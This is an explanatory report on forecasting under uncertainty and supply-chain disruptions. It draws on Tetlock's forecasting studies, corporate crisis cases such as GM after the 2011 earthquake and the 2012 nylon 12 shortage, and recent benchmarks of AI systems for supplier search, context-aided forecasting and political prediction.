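In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. They estimated, for instance, the probabilities that a situation would improve, stay the same or get worse. On average, their forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that project recent trends. Specialists in a region were hardly more accurate about it than well-informed outsiders. Experts who explained most events with one big idea were less accurate and more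 confident than those who combined many ideas.

Tetlock's later work is more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, and working in teams also helped. Most of the top 2% of forecasters in one year, the "superforecasters", did very well again the next year, so their success wasn't all luck. They typically started with how often similar events had happened and revised their estimates in small steps as news came in.

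The time horizon explains some of the difference. Tetlock's experts often had to forecast several years ahead, while most of the tournament's questions had an answer within a year. The question of whether dockworkers will strike next month is more like those in the tournament, but how long a war will keep a strait closed may be more like the questions on which the experts failed.

The importer can't hire superforecasters for every shipment, but it can ask its sources for probabilities and score them. The Brier score, the standard measure in such tournaments, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% earns 0.25, and lower is better. Suppose a freight agent says 90% every time, and the event happens in seven cases out of ten:

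0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

By this measure, the agent is no more useful than someone who always says 50%. If he had said 70% every time, his score would have been 0.21. He is poorly calibrated, meaning his stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. Once the company has enough of his forecasts, it can treat his 90% as 70%.

Statistical models handle political questions poorly because there are few comparable cases and much of the evidence is hard to express in numbers. People therefore usually make the forecasts, but software can combine them. The average of several people's estimates is often more accurate than a typical individual's, provided they don't all rely on the same source.

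### Overrides in a real crisis

Nearly all the evidence on planners comes from ordinary sales and promotions. The forecasts from the four companies date from 2003 to 2005, and those from the European retailer's AI system date from 2019, before the pandemic. None of these studies was designed to measure overrides in a war, a strike or a flood. The changes staff made to forecasts at Shaw's in 2008 and to Instacart's thresholds in 2020 are closer examples, but neither case includes a comparison with what would have happened without them.

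The studies also concern demand, while a planner in a port strike mainly has to change the lead time. A planner who expects too much from promotions may also expect the port to reopen too soon, though forecasters expected the 2024 American dock strike to last longer than the three days it did.

The existing results are mixed on whether corrections would help in a crisis. Large changes did better than small ones, and people improved a forecast that left out something they knew. But Fildes and colleagues found in a 2006 working paper that changes helped less for products whose sales varied a lot, and Revilla and her co-authors found the least benefit where uncertainty was high. During a strike, a planner often knows some things firmly and others only uncertainly. She may know that the port has closed, a fact the system lacks, much like the broken leg, but her estimate of when it will reopen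 is a political forecast. The evidence for letting her enter the closure is therefore much stronger than the evidence for trusting her reopening date.

A company could test whether its overrides help by saving the system's forecast, the planner's version and the outcome each time. But if overrides help 60% of the time, the company needs about 190 of them to have a good chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. The importer places one order every eight weeks, so collecting that many would take almost 30 years even if the planner changed every order.

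A retailer that reviews 1,250 proposals a week could collect 190 overrides within days, but almost all of them would come from ordinary weeks. A crisis adds fewer independent tests than the number of affected products suggests. If a planner changes the lead times of 500 products because of one dock strike, and the strike ends early, all 500 changes are wrong for the same reason.

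## How are alternative suppliers found during a crisis?

Entering a longer lead time corrects the plan but doesn't supply the missing pumps. If the usual supplier can't deliver, somebody has to find another source, which mostly takes phone calls, factory visits and laboratory tests.

Suppose a river floods the plant that makes the motors for the importer's pumps. The pump factory isn't flooded, and a ship carrying 8,000 of its pumps left yesterday. But the factory has only 2,000 motors in stock, and the motor maker expects repairs to take 20 weeks.

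### The steps of a search

The importer first has to find out that the flood affects it. Suppliers are grouped into tiers by their distance from the buyer. The pump factory sells directly to the importer, so it is in tier 1. The motor maker supplies the factory and is in tier 2, and the company that makes the motor's bearings is in tier 3. The factory has a bill of materials, which lists the parts in its pumps and the parts in each of those parts, but the importer's delivery records cover only tier 1. Unless someone has already asked who makes the motors, the importer won't find out until the factory manager calls to report a problem.

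Tracing takes time even at a well-prepared company. Sheffi's book chapter *A Quake Breaks a Supply Chain* (2020) describes how the chip maker Intel checked 365 materials after the earthquake and tsunami in Japan on 11 March 2011. After four days, Intel knew that its tier 1 suppliers had no serious problems. After nine days, it knew the same about tier 2, but the deeper tiers were worse off. Intel found 60 suppliers with problems, many of them the only makers of some specialised chemical. It found no new problems after the tenth day, but the staff couldn't know that in advance, so they kept asking for at least another month.

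The next step is to count existing stock. The importer has 4,800 pumps in its warehouse, 8,000 at sea and motors for another 2,000, for a total of 14,800 pumps, or 14.8 weeks of sales. Intel looked for such stock at its suppliers and their suppliers. It also made scarce materials last longer. In one case, engineers diluted a chemical, tested the weaker version and used it for eight weeks.

Meanwhile, the buyer lists other companies that make a suitable motor. Old bids, trade directories and competitors' products are good places to look, and the pump factory's engineers may know a few names. Each candidate needs spare capacity and shouldn't depend on the same flooded plant for its own parts. Sanctions, export controls or a patent may rule it out. Intel's contracts often included "have made" rights, which let it ask another company to make a supplier's proprietary material if the supplier couldn't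 deliver.

The new motor also needs qualification, the testing and approval that a new supplier or part must pass before use. Suppose the importer needs one week to agree terms, the tests take eight weeks, and the new maker then needs three weeks to produce the motors. The pumps then take the usual four weeks to arrive. The table compares this with waiting for the flooded plant.

| Source of motors | First new pumps arrive | Time without pumps |
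|---|---|---|
| Flooded maker, after repairs | Week 24 (20 + 4) | 9.2 weeks |
| New maker, 8 weeks of tests | Week 16 (1 + 8 + 3 + 4) | 1.2 weeks |
| New maker, 20 weeks of tests | Week 28 (1 + 20 + 3 + 4) | 13.2 weeks |

If a new maker needs 20 weeks of tests, switching to it is worse than waiting for the flooded maker, whose repairs are expected to take 20 weeks. Intel likewise looked for alternatives with a lead time shorter than the original supplier's recovery time. Using its "have made" rights, which let it hire another company to make a part, was often too slow. The new maker still has some value as insurance, because the flooded maker's repairs might take 40 weeks instead of 20.

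Testing several motors at once is often worth the expense. If each has a 60% chance of passing and the results are independent, testing two gives an 84% chance that at least one passes. If the importer tests one motor at a time and the first fails, new pumps can't arrive before week 24, when the old supplier is back anyway. Intel allowed such tests to go ahead of other engineering work. It also let its buyers place large orders "just in case", including some that they couldn't cancel.

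A qualified maker may have too few motors for everyone. Suppose customers want 15,000 a week and the maker can produce 10,000, so it gives each customer two thirds of its order. The importer needs 1,000, so it has a reason to order 1,500. But if every customer does the same, orders rise to 22,500, each customer receives 44% of its order, and the importer gets 667 motors, the same as if everyone had ordered only what they needed. The inflation also misleads the maker about demand. Buyers therefore try to negotiate a fixed allocation, for instance in return for a longer contract or payment in advance.

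Finally, the importer rations its own sales. If it starts at once, it can make the stock last until week 16 by selling 925 pumps a week instead of 1,000. If it sells as usual for ten weeks, it has 4,800 pumps left for the last six and has to cut sales by 20%. The planner can enter the weekly limit before anyone knows whether the new motor works.

### General Motors after the 2011 earthquake

General Motors (GM) went through all of these steps in the spring of 2011. Only about 2% of its parts by value came from Japan, according to a New York Times article reposted on a car forum by djsanchez2 (2011) as *How GM restored parts production in Japan*. But a truck can't ship without its engine controller, and Sheffi writes that the shortages threatened to close all 16 of GM's plants in less than three weeks.

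Within four days, GM had put together a crisis team of hundreds of employees who worked around the clock. According to Sheffi, their five tasks were to identify the affected parts, find more of them in stock, help suppliers restart, find and approve alternatives, and make the best use of what was left.

The first task grew as GM's staff traced the lower tiers. They began with 390 parts, all from GM's direct suppliers in Japan, but the number rose to 5,830 because suppliers in other countries also used parts or materials from damaged Japanese plants. The New York Times instead counts 118 products that GM had to monitor for shortages. GM didn't learn of problems with 33 of these until early April, mostly because the problems were at companies it rarely dealt with directly. A list of GM's Japanese suppliers, which numbered 145 according to Michigan Public's *Saving GM* (2011), would not have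 shown these problems.

To keep track, GM used what it calls a white space chart, a timeline that ran across a room and had a row for each main assembly plant. Each row showed when the plant would run out of some part and when production could resume, once the old supplier had recovered, a new one had started or engineers had found a way round the shortage. The white space between the two dates was the time the plant would be idle, like the last column of the importer's table. Colours showed how far the team had got with a plan for each production line.

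Staff could shorten the white space, the period without parts, by delaying its start or ending it sooner. According to Sheffi, GM at first expected to shut down at the end of March. Staff found hidden stocks of parts, which postponed that date to mid-April and then to mid-May and gave their colleagues several more weeks to work on repairs and replacements.

Much of the information was available only in Japan. More than 40 GM employees volunteered to go, and one of them visited up to ten suppliers a day by train and bus. Suppliers were reluctant to let a customer see a damaged factory, and some feared that GM had come to drop them. Once they believed otherwise, they accepted help. One supplier had run out of the hydrogen peroxide it used to process electronic components, and another couldn't get steel. GM found new sources of both materials in Korea.

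In these two cases the replacement was for a supplier's supplier, and GM kept buying the same part. Ronald Mills, who ran the engineering side, told the Times that GM wanted to help suppliers restart rather than move the work elsewhere. "We like the parts we had," he said. A part made by the original supplier on its original machines needs little or no new qualification.

The most dangerous shortage was of an electronic controller, which could have stopped up to eight plants and prevented GM from building 75,000 vehicles. The supplier's plant was damaged and had no water or power. After several weeks of work with GM, the supplier moved some production to other sites, and on 15 April GM confirmed that deliveries would resume.

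GM also rationed parts. When deliveries of Hitachi airflow sensors became uncertain in March, it closed its plant in Shreveport, Louisiana, which made slow-selling small pickup trucks, and sent the plant's 2,200 sensors to factories that made more profitable vehicles. Shreveport reopened the following week because Hitachi had resumed production. Michigan Public reports that this was the only plant GM had to shut, while the Times reports that GM briefly idled two.

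By mid-May, five of the 118 products were still a problem for GM. Toyota was much worse off, short of 150 critical parts and running its American plants at about 30% of normal capacity. But those plants got up to 15% of their parts from Japan, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose crisis team was better. The accounts of GM's success also come largely from its own managers. GM remained vulnerable to earthquakes in Japan. After two more in April 2016, it halted four North American plants for two weeks, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Plant Shut-Downs Blamed on Japan Quake* (2016).

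### The missing nylon of 2012

On 31 March 2012 an explosion and fire destroyed an Evonik chemical plant in Marl, Germany. The plant made cyclododecatriene, or CDT, the raw material for nylon 12, a plastic that carmakers use in fuel and brake lines.

A buyer could quickly have listed the other companies that made nylon 12. Plastics Technology's *Flurry of Industry Activity Aims to Bridge Nylon 12 Shortage* names four makers in all: Arkema, EMS-Grivory, Evonik and Ube. But only Evonik made its own CDT. The other three bought theirs from Evonik, BASF or Invista, so they would soon run short too or have to compete for what remained. AI Online, a car industry magazine, called it doubtful that anyone could make up the missing CDT.

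Sources disagree about how much of the world's nylon 12 Evonik supplied. Automotive Logistics wrote that the company met half of the world's demand, while Gardner Business Media's *Carmakers agree to fast track tests of resin substitutes* put its share at about 25%. The higher figure may include a competitor, since AI Online attributes about half of the world's capacity to Evonik and Arkema together. Which figure was right mattered little to a carmaker, because both companies needed CDT.

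Other plastics were the remaining option, but carmakers couldn't simply switch to them. CHEManager (2012) reported that because fuel lines affect emissions, any substitute had to pass strict tests, and a company that used an untested one risked lawsuits and warranty claims once the cars were on the road. The Detroit Bureau noted that the material also had to withstand the alcohol in fuels like E85.

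The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, held an emergency meeting in April that drew more than 200 representatives of carmakers and suppliers. According to PlasticsToday, one aim was to find out how much nylon 12 existed and how much the industry could still make. AIAG's technical committees then wrote a shorter procedure for testing substitutes. Eight vehicle makers agreed to support it: Chrysler, Ford, GM, Harley-Davidson, Honda, Hyundai-Kia, PACCAR and Volkswagen.

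A common testing procedure saves a lot of work when everyone needs the same material. PCI's *Evonik Offers Substitutes for Polyamide 12* (2012) reported that Evonik itself soon offered compounds based on four other nylons that didn't require CDT. A fuel-line maker that had to test four plastics under eight customers' separate rules would need 32 series of tests. Under a single set of rules it would need four, although each customer would still have to approve the result for its own cars. Competing carmakers lose little by cooperating in this way, because none of them uses its fuel-line plastic to sell cars.

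Nylon 12 had been in short supply before, and The Detroit Bureau reported that suppliers were already working on alternatives when the plant burned down. One of Evonik's substitutes was in use in cars. Fuel-line makers also declared force majeure, which excuses a company from its contractual obligations after an event beyond its control. AI Online explained that such declarations let carmakers fast-track the approval of new materials.

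AIAG's David Lalain later told Just Auto that carmakers had already put many alternatives into use. His organisation ran the effort, so he had an interest in saying this. Evonik's rebuilt plant was fully operating again less than a year after the fire, according to Plastics Technology's *Evonik Resumes Full Production of Nylon 12*. A test programme of the usual length might have finished too late to help much.

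Competitors and suppliers can also share production. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a 1997 fire at Aisin, which made nearly all of Toyota's brake valves. Within days, other companies in Toyota's network were making the valves on their own machines, though some had never made one before. This worked because general-purpose machine tools could make the part from Aisin's drawings. When an earthquake damaged the Riken piston-ring plant in 2007, substitute production proved too difficult, and the rescue effort went into repairing the plant.

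### A war, a flood and a trade dispute

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 interrupted the supply of wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a car's electrical parts. The German supplier Leoni stopped work at its two plants in western Ukraine, and Volkswagen and BMW had to halt production at several German factories. Each harness is designed for a particular model and assembled largely by hand, so a carmaker can't use another model's harness. Harness makers therefore began to duplicate the Ukrainian production at their plants in other countries. The carmakers knew these suppliers and had already approved the design, but the new sites still needed assembly boards and trained workers. Leoni's Ukrainian employees returned to work within weeks, despite air raid alarms.

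In the autumn of 2011, floods in Thailand stopped a large share of the world's production of hard disk drives. Western Digital's plants flooded. Its competitor Seagate's factories in the country stayed dry, but floods hit some of its component suppliers. A computer maker that turned from Western Digital to Seagate was therefore asking for drives that Seagate also struggled to build. In December, Fortune (2011) reported that, according to Seagate's chief executive, sophisticated customers had started to ask for longer supply contracts.

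Fortune's article also shows how a replacement can fail for an unrelated reason. After the Japanese earthquake, Nissan recovered faster than its Japanese rivals because it raised output at plants elsewhere, including one in Tennessee. It also raised output in Thailand, where the floods then slowed production.

A political dispute disrupted supplies from the chip maker Nexperia in 2025, though none of its factories was damaged. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, and it packages most of its chips in China. The Dutch government took powers over the company at the end of September, and a few days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The chips were simple diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each, and other companies sold the same types. But the European carmakers' association ACEA warned in October that approving new suppliers for specific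 components and expanding their production would take several months, while stocks would last only a few weeks. Honda cut production in North America. China began to grant exemptions in November, after talks between governments, so supply recovered largely for political reasons. Buyers therefore needed to forecast whether the two governments would settle before replacement chips passed their tests.

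### How easily do companies switch?

Case histories favour companies that coped, so economists have looked for the effects of supplier disruptions in larger samples. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat studied major natural disasters in the United States over about three decades. Listed American companies must disclose their largest customers, so they could see which firms had a supplier in a disaster area. They compared these firms' sales growth with that of similar firms whose suppliers were unharmed.

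When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, a large drop given that a single supplier typically provides a small share of what a company buys. The effect came mainly from suppliers of specialised inputs. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these by whether the product trades on an exchange or has a published price, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it holds. The customers' other suppliers lost sales too, because a company missing one input needs less of the others, as in the importer's case, where a pump factory without motors has no use for more casings.

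Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar used the 2011 earthquake in Japan to make a more direct measurement. They studied American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which imported many of their inputs from Japan. In the months after the earthquake, the subsidiaries' output fell roughly one-for-one with their imports. The Federal Reserve published a short account of the work as *The Role of Global Supply Chains in the Transmission of Shocks* (2016), and the full study appeared as *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2019).

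That pattern is what happens when a factory follows a fixed recipe:

pumps = the smaller of (motors, casings)

If the motor accounts for 30% of a pump's cost and half of the motors are missing, output falls by half, not 15%. Economists measure how easily a company can swap inputs with an elasticity, the percentage by which its mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A fixed recipe, such as one motor per pump, has an elasticity of zero. Boehm and his co-authors estimated an elasticity of about 0.2 between different materials for these subsidiaries, so a 10% change in relative price would shift the mix by only about 2%.

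The subsidiaries bought many parts from their own parent companies, and those parts may be unusually hard to replace. Other importers of Japanese goods appeared to substitute somewhat more easily. The estimates also cover only the months after the shock, which is hardly enough time to qualify a new supplier. Still, the estimates explain how GM could spend 2% of its parts budget in Japan and face the closure of every plant.

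Over several years, companies do change suppliers. *Firm Adaptation in Production Networks*, by Clare Balboni, Johannes Boehm and Mazhar Waseem, uses tax records of transactions between firms in Pakistan. After major floods, affected firms bought from more suppliers and shifted their purchases towards suppliers in less flood-prone areas and those they could reach by safer roads. This protects them in the next flood, but it is too slow to fill a gap of a few weeks in the current one.

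### Software that proposes suppliers

A search tool is most useful for standard inputs, because a newly found supplier can soon deliver them. For specialised inputs, it may help more with tracing which companies depend on which others than with finding new suppliers.

The simplest tool is a supplier database, which lists companies by product, place and certificates. The importer's buyer can search it for makers of 2-kilowatt motors outside the flooded province. A knowledge graph also stores how companies, parts and places are connected, with each one as a point and relations such as "supplies" or "contains" as lines between them. The buyer can then also exclude motor makers that get their bearings from the flooded province. This check would have revealed the common dependence on CDT in 2012 if someone had entered who bought it from whom.

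The graph is hard to fill. Researchers first trained models to guess missing links from the known ones, then used software to extract links from news and company reports. The newest approach uses agents, which *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* defines as systems that may use a language model to plan steps, call other software and act within set limits. *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) proposes agents that watch for disruptions and work out a response across several tiers.

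*Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such a search. Its system splits a question into smaller searches. Several agents search the web, including company filings, supplier directories and industry forums, while others draw conclusions and enter companies and their relations in a graph. Each entry has an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, based on how well the search results agree. The system then searches again where uncertainty is highest, and stops when further rounds hardly reduce it. One question costs 20 to 45 cents.

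When asked which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines, the system built a graph of 28 nodes and 45 links, from the mines through refiners and battery makers to cars. Uncertainty was below 0.1 for links between factories and products, but above 0.3 for links between mines and refiners. So public information is sparsest in the deep tiers of the supply chain, where GM and Intel found many of their problems.

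Long and colleagues wrote 80 questions, 20 of each kind in the table. For questions with a single answer, the score is the share answered correctly. For the others, it is the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed items that are correct with the share of all correct items that were found. The highest possible F1 score is 1.

| Type of question | Claude Opus 4.6, no web search | Qwen3 with web search | Helicase |
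|---|---|---|---|
| One well-documented fact | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Several well-documented facts | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| One obscure fact | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| A network of obscure facts | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.85 |

The comparison is less favourable to Helicase than it looks because it didn't include a strong model with a search engine. Claude, a strong language model that newer ones have since overtaken, wasn't allowed to search, and the systems that could search used a much weaker model. The samples are also small. Twenty correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy of 86% at the usual 95% confidence level.

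A buyer also needs to be able to check the answer. Helicase answered all the questions about single obscure facts correctly, but cited suitable sources for only 65% of them. When asked about ingredients in Procter & Gamble shampoos, Claude listed some of the right products but named suppliers that were wrong or unsupported. The scoring counted "I don't know" as an error, although a planner in a crisis would much rather hear that than spend days contacting the wrong company.

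The uncertainty scores need some caution too. Long and colleagues call them calibrated, but average confidence and average correctness differed by 25 percentage points. If the system was overconfident, facts to which it gave 90% on average were right about 65% of the time. One cause may be the way it combines evidence. When new searches support a fact, the system multiplies the uncertainties, so three searches at 0.4 each give:

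0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

This is justified if the searches found independent sources. If three trade magazines copied one mistaken press release, the uncertainty should have stayed at 0.4. Long and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point out that no web search can find private contracts, secret formulas or informal relationships.

Their questions cover who supplies whom today, not who could supply a new customer next month. A motor maker that serves a rival pump company has probably passed similar tests, but the rival may already have reserved its spare capacity. The motor maker's website won't list that capacity, which can change within an hour of the flood.

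*Business Arena* (2026) simulates part of this problem in a marketplace for testing agents. Agents choose among 965 offers from 831 suppliers, some of which overstate their quality or promise faster delivery than they can manage. An agent finds this out only after ordering, so it has to keep backup suppliers and learn which ones to trust. The importer would also find out only after ordering. If the new motor maker promises three weeks and takes six, the first pumps arrive in week 19, and the gap grows from 1.2 weeks to 4.2.

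AI agents have also begun to negotiate with suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The paper tested language models on a standard bargaining problem between a buyer and a supplier, and concludes that weaker models need an automatic check of the profit on their deals, while lighter monitoring is enough for stronger ones. These routine contracts are mostly about price. After a flood, a motor maker with more orders than it can fill can choose its customers, and the importer's buyer may do better by offering to send two engineers and a truckload of bearings than by negotiating on price.

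## Can language models supply the context themselves?

When a freight agent warns the importer of a strike, the planner has to work out how the strike will affect deliveries. A language model in her place would have to do the same, and without the agent it would also have to find news of the strike. Researchers usually test these two abilities separately. The best models are now good at using a text they are given, but much less reliable at finding the right one.

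### Using a text that somebody supplies

Context is Key, a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks by Williams and colleagues, tests only how well models use text they are given. Each task pairs a series of numbers with text that a forecaster needs to predict the series well. In one task, the numbers are cash withdrawals from an ATM, and the text says when the machine will be inaccessible. Withdrawals fall to zero during that period, which a forecaster could not predict from the earlier numbers alone.

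The model makes 25 forecasts for each test case, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The benchmark builds on a standard measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between the forecasts

Suppose a strike raises the importer's lead time from 4 weeks to 10. A model that was certain of 4 weeks scores 6, and one that was certain of 7 scores 3. A model that put half of its forecasts at 4 and half at 10 scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. It would also have scored 1.5 if the lead time had stayed at 4, so it beats the model that was certain of 7 in both cases.

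Williams and colleagues give half the weight in their score to the period that the text affects, however short it is. If a strike affects two weeks out of ten, an error in a strike week counts four times as much as an error in any other week. They also penalize forecasts that break a limit stated in the text. They rescale the scores, where 0 is perfect, to average them across tasks.

Among the 2024 models tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an error of 0.473 without the text and 0.159 with it, a reduction of about two thirds. With the text, the error for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 0.441 to 0.274. Chronos-Large, a pretrained numerical model that can't read text, had an error of 0.326. Both language models were less accurate than Chronos-Large without the text and more accurate with it.

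Some forecasts missed by more than five times the range of the actual values, including GPT-4o's on a task whose text used scientific notation. Williams and colleagues capped the score for such a miss at 5, but if all 355 test cases had equal weight, seven such misses would still add about 0.1 to a model's average. These misses are why GPT-4o had a worse average than Llama even though it ranked slightly better on the typical task. On tasks with information about causes, adding the text worsened GPT-4o's score from 0.504 to 0.858. An importer that used such a model would need the limit on automatic orders even if the model were usually right.

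Newer models make much smaller errors. In the comparison in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest error, at 0.108. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with a fifteenth of Llama's parameters, scored 0.151 without any special training. *TimeBraid* (2026) breaks the scores down by kind of context. The table adds Chronos-Large from the original study.

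| Model | All tasks | Information about the future | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Large (can't read the text) | 0.326 | 0.379 | 0.460 |
| GPT-4o | 0.257 | 0.159 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 0.414 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.252 |

Small differences in these scores mean little, because reported scores for the same model vary. Chen and colleagues list three published scores for Llama 3.1 405B, ranging from 0.143 to 0.173. They measured 0.358 for the numerical model Chronos-2, while *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) reports 0.265.

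The difference between the last two columns is too large to explain in this way. The newer models are very good at using information about the future, such as "The port will be closed for six weeks." They are worse at working out from a text which variables drive the series. The ATM task is also easier than most of a planner's work, because a closed machine obviously dispenses no cash. A planner who hears that a port will close still has to estimate how long the ships will queue afterwards.

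### Explaining the effect but not applying it

*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) asked models to explain how the text should change the forecast before making it. Ashok and colleagues compared each explanation with a reference answer that five people had checked, and counted a forecast as improved if the text cut the error in the affected period by at least half.

Models with 14 billion parameters or more consistently gave correct explanations, but their forecasts often didn't improve. This "execution gap" was smaller in larger models but persisted in the most advanced ones tested. In the importer's case, a model might correctly explain that the weeks without stock should not count, then forecast 900 pumps a week instead of 1,000. A planner who reads only the explanation would approve the forecast, so she needs to check the number too.

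Two changes to the procedure helped. The first was to have the language model correct a numerical model's forecast instead of writing its own, which cut the error by up to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.110 when it corrected forecasts from Chronos-Large. This method suits a company that already has a planning system, because the system can keep forecasting ordinary demand.

The other was to show the model a solved task of the same kind. According to Chen and colleagues, this improved Llama's score from 0.173 to 0.129. The importer could provide its record of the last dock strike, including how late each ship was, but it would have no such record the first time a strait closed.

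### Finding the text

Context is Key gives the model only text that is true and relevant. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the model find the evidence itself. For each of 279 forecasts, the model has to search 10,342 documents for evidence that is spread over several of them. There are also about 25 misleading documents per forecast.

For the importer, a misleading document might describe a strike at another port, last year's strike at the right port, or a strike that stops grain exports but not containers. Documents that contradicted the recorded numbers, such as a report of falling sales when sales had risen, misled the search agents most often.

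The best agent, OpenAI's Codex, recovered 27.9% of the evidence, and the other four recovered less than 5%. Codex found about half of the right documents but often failed to extract the relevant evidence from them. Summaries also lost figures and words like "may". If "the union may strike" becomes "the union will strike", the planning system treats a 40% chance of a strike as a certainty.

Tang and colleagues then passed the results to three forecasters and measured the forecasters' errors on a scaled version of the CRPS. Aurora made no real use of the text, and its error stayed between 0.48 and 0.49 whatever text it received. The table shows the errors of the other two, a small Gemini model and an agent called MoiraiAgent.

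| Text given to the forecaster | Gemini | MoiraiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| The correct text | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| What Codex found | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| What Bench2Future, a weaker agent, found | 0.649 | 0.539 |

MoiraiAgent gained about a quarter as much from Codex's results as from the correct text, and Gemini gained almost nothing. With the weaker agent's results, both did far worse than with no text. A company that connects a poor search tool to a good forecaster may therefore get worse forecasts than it would without the tool.

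On the 80 tasks written by experts, Codex found 26% of the evidence that explained past figures but only 16% of the evidence about coming events, which is the kind the importer mostly needs.

The documents are synthetic, so it's hard to know how well the agents would do with real news. Tang and colleagues expect worse results, because real sources conflict and their origin is often unclear. But the researchers designed the misleading documents to cause wrong forecasts, which most news about a port doesn't do.

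### Predicting disruptions from the news

*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) tests whether a language model can predict disruptions from real news. The model receives recent articles and the last two monthly values of a supply disruption index, which economists calculate from trade data. It estimates the probability of a disruption in the following month. The test covers 25 countries and 88 products.

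A disruption here means that the index rises by at least one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes, or 0.35 for furniture. If monthly changes follow a bell curve, a rise of that size happens in about 16% of months, or about twice a year. Most of these events are therefore ordinary bad months, which a company might cover with its safety stock.

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025. After each answer, the model received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. The reward for a 90% forecast was −0.11 if it was right and −2.30 if it was wrong. Over many questions, the total reward is highest when the model gives each outcome the probability that the evidence supports.

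The test had 452 questions from the next four months, about 47 of which ended in a disruption. The table shows the Brier scores (average squared errors) and how many of each model's 46 most confident warnings were right, calculated from the published percentages.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Correct warnings out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 16 |
| Historical rate for every question | 0.095 | – |
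| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.143 | 6 |

GPT-5 did worse than always predicting 14.9%, the disruption rate in the training data. Its most confident warnings were right no more often than if the same number of questions had been picked at random, which would have caught about five disruptions. Some of the trained model's lead over the historical rate is because disruptions were rarer in the test months. But even always predicting the true rate for those months, 10.4%, would have scored 0.093.

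Of the trained model's 46 warnings, 30 were false alarms, and it missed 31 of the 47 disruptions. The warnings can still be useful, because at the costs in the importer's strike example, extra stock is worth holding if the chance of needing it is above 25%, and 35% of the warnings were right. But with only 46 warnings, the true share of correct ones could be anywhere from 23% to 49%, and the range is wider if one event affected several products at once.

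The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the news, because Turtel and colleagues compared the model with a constant rate but not with a formula that uses the index's own recent movements. In their sample answer, the trained model first calculates probabilities between 16% and 35% from the index alone, then describes the news as mixed and gives 30%. They also had a language model review the reasoning in all the answers. The share that used a statistical model rose from 48% to 100% with training, while the share that linked a piece of news to the outcome rose only from 67% to 70%. The training may have improved the model's use of statistics more than its use of the news.

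All three researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which develops the training method. They published the test questions, so others can check the result. They left out data from before 2022 to avoid the extreme volatility of the pandemic. That makes sense for a first test, but it means the study provides little evidence about how the method performs in a crisis. The test also doesn't cover the collapse of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, because its last question concerned February.

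### Political forecasts by models and people

In that test, GPT-5 had one prompt and a fixed set of articles, but specialised forecasting systems do much more research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that they usually consist of an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a program that leads it through a long research process. Some use several companies' models, which investigate parts of a question and debate the answer.

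The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which such systems compete with its professional forecasters on questions about politics, technology, health and other subjects. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027. The table shows the average score of a team of the best bots relative to the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of 0 means the two sides did equally well.

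| Tournament | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to show that either side is better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. The choice of bot also matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

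AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won for the first time in September 2026 and that others came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were about as good as superforecasters on its own set of questions.

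*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that language models are now close to matching the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, so he has an interest in the matter, but he has also changed his mind in public.

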